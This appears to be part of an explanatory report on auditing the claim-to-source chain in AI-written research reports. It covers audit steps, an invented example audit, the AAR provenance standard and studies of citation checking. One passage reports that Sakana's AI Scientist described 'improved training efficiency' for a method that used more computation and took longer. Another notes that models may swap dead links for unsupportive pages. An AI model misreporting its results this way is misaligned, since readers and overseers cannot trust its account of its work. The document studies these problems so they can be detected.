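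Rao and colleagues also gave three models a tool for checking their own URLs. The share of dead URLs fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This large improvement in one link of the chain raises the upper limit on intact chains, but the number of intact chains may rise by less, because a model can replace a dead URL with a live page that doesn't support the claim. GPT-5.1 also gave only about 11 URLs per question with the tool, compared with 46 in the main test, so it may have removed some citations without replacing them. To measure the change in intact chains, a developer would have to repeat the claim and passage checks on the corrected answers.

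## How would an audit of the whole chain be run?

A full-chain audit tests all four links on the same claims. Two people with a spreadsheet can audit a single report this way in nine steps.

1. Write down the conclusion that the audit should support or refute, such as "This report's evidence justifies buying the software."
2. Save the report, list its claims, and mark the key claims, meaning those on which its own conclusion depends.
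3. Check every key claim and a random sample of the rest.
4. On the day the audit starts, save a dated copy of every source that these claims cite.
5. Run the checks in order (claim, citation, passage, reliability) and stop at the first link that doesn't pass.
6. Copy the exact passage into the record, along with whatever in the document counts most strongly against the claim.
7. Mark each link "pass", "fail" or "unresolved" and give the reason. Leave a link blank if the audit never reached it.
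8. Have a second person judge a random quarter of the claims without seeing the first person's verdicts.
9. Publish the counts for each link and for the whole chain.

Writing the conclusion first stops the team from fitting it to the results. It also settles which claims are key. For example, the scheme's launch date would matter to someone writing the scheme's history, but it hardly matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy the software.

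Pages may have changed since the writer cited them, so if the report is months old, the team should also look in a web archive for copies from around the date of writing.

Judging only a quarter of the claims twice is a compromise, because judging them all twice is better practice but doubles the work. Zhou and colleagues want at least two trained people to label every case independently before anyone resolves the disagreements. They would calculate agreement from the original labels, because the resolved labels hide how often the labellers differed.

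### One complete record

This is a record for the claim about waiting times. The documents are invented, as before.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as printed | "The scheme cut routine waits by 30% in its first year." |
| Claim with its context | The outpatient scheme cut the average wait for a routine appointment at participating hospitals by 30% in its first year. |
| Role in the report | Key: the recommendation to buy depends on it |
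| Claim link | Pass. It is a checkable result with its own citation. |
| Citation link | Pass. The link opened on 5 October 2026, and the title, author and year match. |
| Saved copy | evaluation-2026-10-05.pdf, with its hash |
| Supporting passages | Page 14: "At the 12 participating hospitals, the average wait for a routine appointment fell from 50 days to 35 in the scheme's first year." Page 22: "Waits at comparable hospitals outside the scheme did not change." |
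| Strongest passage against | Page 23: "We could not separate the effect of the reminders from that of the extra clinics." |
| Passage link | Pass. A fall from 50 to 35 is 30%, and the comparison supports "cut". The reminders and the clinics were both part of the scheme, so page 23 doesn't weaken this claim. |
| Reliability link | Pass for this claim. A public audit office compared the hospitals itself. The auditor found no interest in the result and no correction by 5 October 2026. |
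| Where the auditor stopped | At the evaluation, because the office did the comparison |
| Whole chain | Intact |
| Who and how long | First auditor, 11 minutes. The second auditor reached the same verdicts independently. |

A program calculates the hash from the file's contents, so any change to the file produces a different hash. Zhou and colleagues point out that comparing hashes reveals a change but can't show that the file was genuine or that the verdict was right. In their specification, a correction becomes a new version of the record that points back to the old one, so the original decision stays visible.

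### An invented audit of 40 claims

Suppose the report on the hospital software makes 200 claims that need a citation, and its recommendation depends on 16 of them. The team checks all 16 key claims and 24 of the other 184, chosen at random. Each cell in the table gives passes, failures and unresolved cases, in that order.

| Check | Key claims (16) | Other claims (24) | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
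| Claim link | 15 / 1 / 0 | 22 / 2 / 0 | 37 / 3 / 0 |
| Citation link | 15 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 1 / 1 | 35 / 1 / 1 |
| Passage link | 8 / 6 / 1 | 17 / 2 / 1 | 25 / 8 / 2 |
| Reliability link | 4 / 3 / 1 | 15 / 1 / 1 | 19 / 4 / 2 |
| Whole chain: intact / broken / unresolved | 4 / 10 / 2 | 15 / 6 / 3 | 19 / 16 / 5 |

At least 10 of the 16 key claims have a broken chain, so the evidence cited in the report doesn't justify its recommendation. The software may still be worth buying, because a claim with a broken chain can be true. The count of broken chains has no sampling error, since the team checked every key claim, but it depends on the verdicts being correct. The second person should read all 10 failures before the team publishes anything.

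The writer can also use the counts to see what to fix. One key claim needs a citation, six need new wording or a different passage, and three need a better source.

An estimated 119 of the report's 200 chains, or 60%, are intact. This adds the 4 intact chains among the key claims to the random sample's result scaled up to the 184 claims it represents (4 + 184 × 15/24 = 119). The unscaled sample rate of 19 in 40, or 48%, shouldn't be used for the whole report, because key claims make up 40% of the sample but only 8% of the report, and their chains were intact much less often. If every unresolved claim turned out to be sound, the estimate would rise to 72%. Sampling error widens the range to roughly 41% to 84%, so the audit can't establish whether most of the report's chains are intact.

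How the audit treats unresolved claims can change its result. In *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI answers about the news, raters mark a claim "false" only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and "true" otherwise, even when the case is ambiguous. A similar rule could raise the number of intact chains in this audit from 19 to 24 without any new evidence.

### The Auditable Autonomous Research standard

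An auditor working this way has to reconstruct the path from each claim to its evidence. Rasheed and colleagues want the agent to record that path while it writes. In February 2026 they proposed the Auditable Autonomous Research (AAR) standard. Under it, independent reviewers should be able to verify a report using only the report, its sources and the stored record, with far less effort than the report took to produce. A system doesn't meet the standard if reviewers have to rerun experiments or piece the reasoning together from logs.

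In one example, the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana, tried to train a neural network with less computation. Its method used 23% more computing operations and took 18% longer, but the system's paper still reported "improved training efficiency" because accuracy had risen. Outside evaluators spent hours going through code and logs to work out what had happened.

The standard has four measures:

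| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to sources / all claims |
| Provenance soundness | Cited claim and source pairs in which the source entails the claim / all such pairs |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the system detects and reports / all conflicts between its sources |
| Audit effort | Average minutes a domain expert needs to verify a claim, using the stored path and the cited sources |

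To assess provenance soundness, a checker gives each pair an entailment score between 0 and 1, and the pair counts as sound if its score is above a threshold chosen for the field. Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating audit effort automatically by counting the steps and sources in a claim's path. This count could mislead, because a one-step path may end at a 400-page document.

Contradiction transparency covers some omissions that the four links miss. An agent that retrieved both evaluations of the hospital scheme but reported only the favorable one would score 0 out of 1. The measure can't count evidence that the agent never retrieved, and it is undefined when the sources don't conflict.

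The stored record is a network, or graph, with three kinds of entry:

- A source entry holds the link, an excerpt and the time of retrieval.
- A reasoning entry holds an inference, such as working out 30% from 50 and 35, with its type (deduction, induction or synthesis) and the model that made it.
- A claim entry holds the statement and its place in the report.

Labelled connections show whether one entry supports, contradicts, refines or depends on another. Rasheed and colleagues argue that checking a report after it is written can't recover reasoning that nobody stored, and comes too late to stop an early error from spreading. They would therefore check claims during writing, record each source's reliability as part of those checks, and keep unverified claims out of the finished report.

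One weakness is that the same model might write the claim, choose the excerpt and score the support. If so, a stored connection labelled "supports" is the verdict of a model judging its own work. Somebody still has to read the passage, although the stored connection saves the auditor from searching for it.

Rasheed and colleagues score one illustrative example, a question about whether retrieval makes answers more accurate, but have not tested the standard on real reports. Without a stored record, coverage is 0.33, soundness 0.25 and transparency 0, and all three rise to 1.0 with one. The example illustrates how the formulas work, but it doesn't show that stored records improve reports, and it doesn't measure audit effort.

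The nearest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared Xcientist, which stores its source passages, with three rival systems. For 12 of Xcientist's 103 claims (12%) and 34 of the rivals' 59 (58%), they couldn't tell whether the sources contained the findings attributed to them. The systems differ in other ways too, so storage may not explain the whole gap.

### Records that systems already provide

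Some products now show the passage behind an answer as well as a link to the document. Elicit, a research assistant that fills tables with details from papers, displays retrieved passages that closely match each entry. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) showed interviewees mock-ups of chatbot citations that open a panel with excerpts from the cited page.

When a citation gives the exact span, the auditor can check the passage faster but should still read the text around it. In the record above, an excerpt from page 14 would have established that waits fell but left out the comparison showing that the scheme caused the fall.

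The reporting checklist by Ding and colleagues is for papers about research agents. None of its eight items mentions citations, but four would still help someone who audits them. The percentages refer to the 24 systems in their survey.

| Checklist item | Systems that meet it | Use in a citation audit |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds or execution traces | 38% | Shows which pages the agent opened and which it left out |
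| Number of attempts and the rule for selecting results | 67% | Shows whether somebody picked the best of many reports |
| Method for checking novelty | 38% | Supports claims such as "no earlier study has tried this", which no single passage can establish |
| A reviewer other than the system that wrote the text | Not measured | Keeps a model from approving its own citations |

Ding and colleagues require a trace to include the prompts, tool calls, model and outputs needed to reconstruct the run, so a screenshot or a selected transcript isn't enough. They also require a novelty check to name the literature searched and include a sample that somebody verified independently.

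### What does checking a claim cost?

Researchers have measured how long people take to compare a claim with evidence, but not how long a full-chain audit takes. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people judge details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. As evidence, each person saw either the whole article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or another model's explanation of the answer.

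| Evidence shown | Seconds per judgment | Correct judgments | Wrong answers accepted | Trust in the AI (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | about 26% | 4.1 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | about 19% | 4.3 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | about 60% | 5.4 |

The fourth column is calculated from the study's averages. People who read the explanations were fastest, but they accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Their overall accuracy looks good only because most answers were right and they accepted nearly all of them. An auditor is looking for errors, so saving 20 seconds doesn't justify missing that many.

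The experiment may exaggerate the danger. Irons and colleagues told participants that another AI would check each answer, but their prompt told the model to justify the answer. An AI judge with neutral instructions might mislead people less. For answers that listed or summarized several points, people did somewhat better with the whole article than with the retrieved paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance.

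Harder claims take longer to check. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) had 22 people check statistical claims in an article against its dataset, with both AI and manual tools. Sessions averaged 24.3 minutes and produced about six verdicts each. That is roughly four minutes per verdict, which matches the time Seo and colleagues needed for difficult cases. Of the 133 verdicts, 15 were "unverifiable".

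At four minutes each, the 35 passage checks in the invented audit would take two hours and 20 minutes. Tracing who produced the sources, and how, would take extra time. Neither study gives a cost. Irons and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour, or 80 cents for four minutes. An expert paid $90 an hour would cost $6 per claim.

Better AI writing won't necessarily make checking faster. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases and changed only about 8% of the content. Their reviews took as long as before, because they were still responsible for every statement and had to verify each one. A team can save time by checking fewer minor claims, but it shouldn't skip a key claim because the report reads well.

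### When to stop following sources

A cited document often relies on other documents. A news article might take the 30% figure from a press release that summarizes the audit office's evaluation, which uses hospital records. In Rasheed and colleagues' graph, the path always ends at the source the agent retrieved, even if that source is the news article. This keeps the graph simple, but it doesn't show where the newspaper got the figure.

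An auditor could instead continue until one of these things happens:

- The path reaches whoever made the measurement, took the decision or saw the event. The auditor judges reliability there.
- The remaining steps can't change the audit's conclusion.
- The path loops back to an earlier document, or reaches one that repeats the figure without a source. The reliability link fails.
- The time limit runs out, say after 15 minutes for a key claim and five for any other. The reliability link is unresolved.

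In the hospital example, the auditor stops at the evaluation. Checking the hospital records would mean redoing the office's analysis, which would test whether the claim is true rather than whether the citation gives good grounds for it.

The news article can still pass if it names the evaluation and reports it correctly, since a reader could also trace the claim to the evaluation. If the article names no source and the auditor finds the evaluation through a separate search, the link fails and the writer should cite the evaluation directly.

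Existing audits also set limits. Wu and colleagues cap the extra web search in CompareDR, and Wang and colleagues gave their comparison of AI scientist systems a fixed budget. A lower limit leaves more claims unresolved, so a team should publish its limit with its results.

### Who should run the audit?

An outsider can check all four links using the finished report and its sources. Outsiders usually can't see the agent's search logs, which its developers hold, but they are more independent because the developers benefit from a good result.

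An auditor needs the logs to find out what the agent read and left out. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a study of how brands appear in AI search, cites research that distinguishes the pages a model visited from those it cited, and warns against treating displayed citations as a full record of the search. An outsider therefore can't calculate contradiction transparency from the citations alone. Ding and colleagues describe a similar problem in safety testing, where critics argue that restricted access makes outside evaluators miss more faults.

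The outsider and the developer can divide the work. The outsider chooses the reports and claims, because the developer could choose its best ones, and completes the four checks. The developer then hands over the logs, and the outsider searches them for omitted evidence without changing the earlier verdicts. The developer could publish each log's hash on the day the agent writes the report, to show that nobody has edited the log since.

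An organization that buys the reports may be better placed than either to run the audit. It wants to know about errors before it acts on the reports, and it can make access to the logs a condition of the contract. But its auditors would have to be willing to publish results that embarrass the colleagues who chose the product.

### Do readers open citations?

If readers checked citations themselves, they would find many of these faults without an audit. The available evidence suggests that few do.

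Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 for *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. About 18% of the participants' Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary with links to its sources. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to those pages. The researchers counted only the first three links and collected the summaries the following month, so they may have missed some clicks. Many people also search Google for a quick fact that they have little reason to check.

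In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems, without mentioning the references. Although this task gave the students a reason to check the references, they hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of them in every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

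Participants in *Seeing to Think?* (2026) wrote essays with an AI assistant and saw about 26 citations each. They clicked about four times on average with an interface that hid a citation's content until they clicked its badge, and about once with three other interfaces. Most citations apparently went unopened, even though the writing task called for sources.

These studies cover short answers, and people who commission a long research report may check more carefully. But a long report can contain a hundred citations, and nobody is likely to open them all. An auditor should therefore put each verdict beside the claim instead of in an appendix.

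It is harder to tell whether citations alone raise trust. Ouyang and Narechania's students rated their satisfaction with most systems above 4 out of 5, including some with poor references, so unchecked citations at least didn't put them off. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the explanations raised trust in the AI that produced the answers, although people trusted the explanations no more than they trusted the articles or paragraphs. But everyone in that experiment had some evidence to consult, and all the systems the students used supplied references. To isolate the effect of a citation, researchers would need to show people the same answer with no citations, with sound ones and with ones that don't support it.
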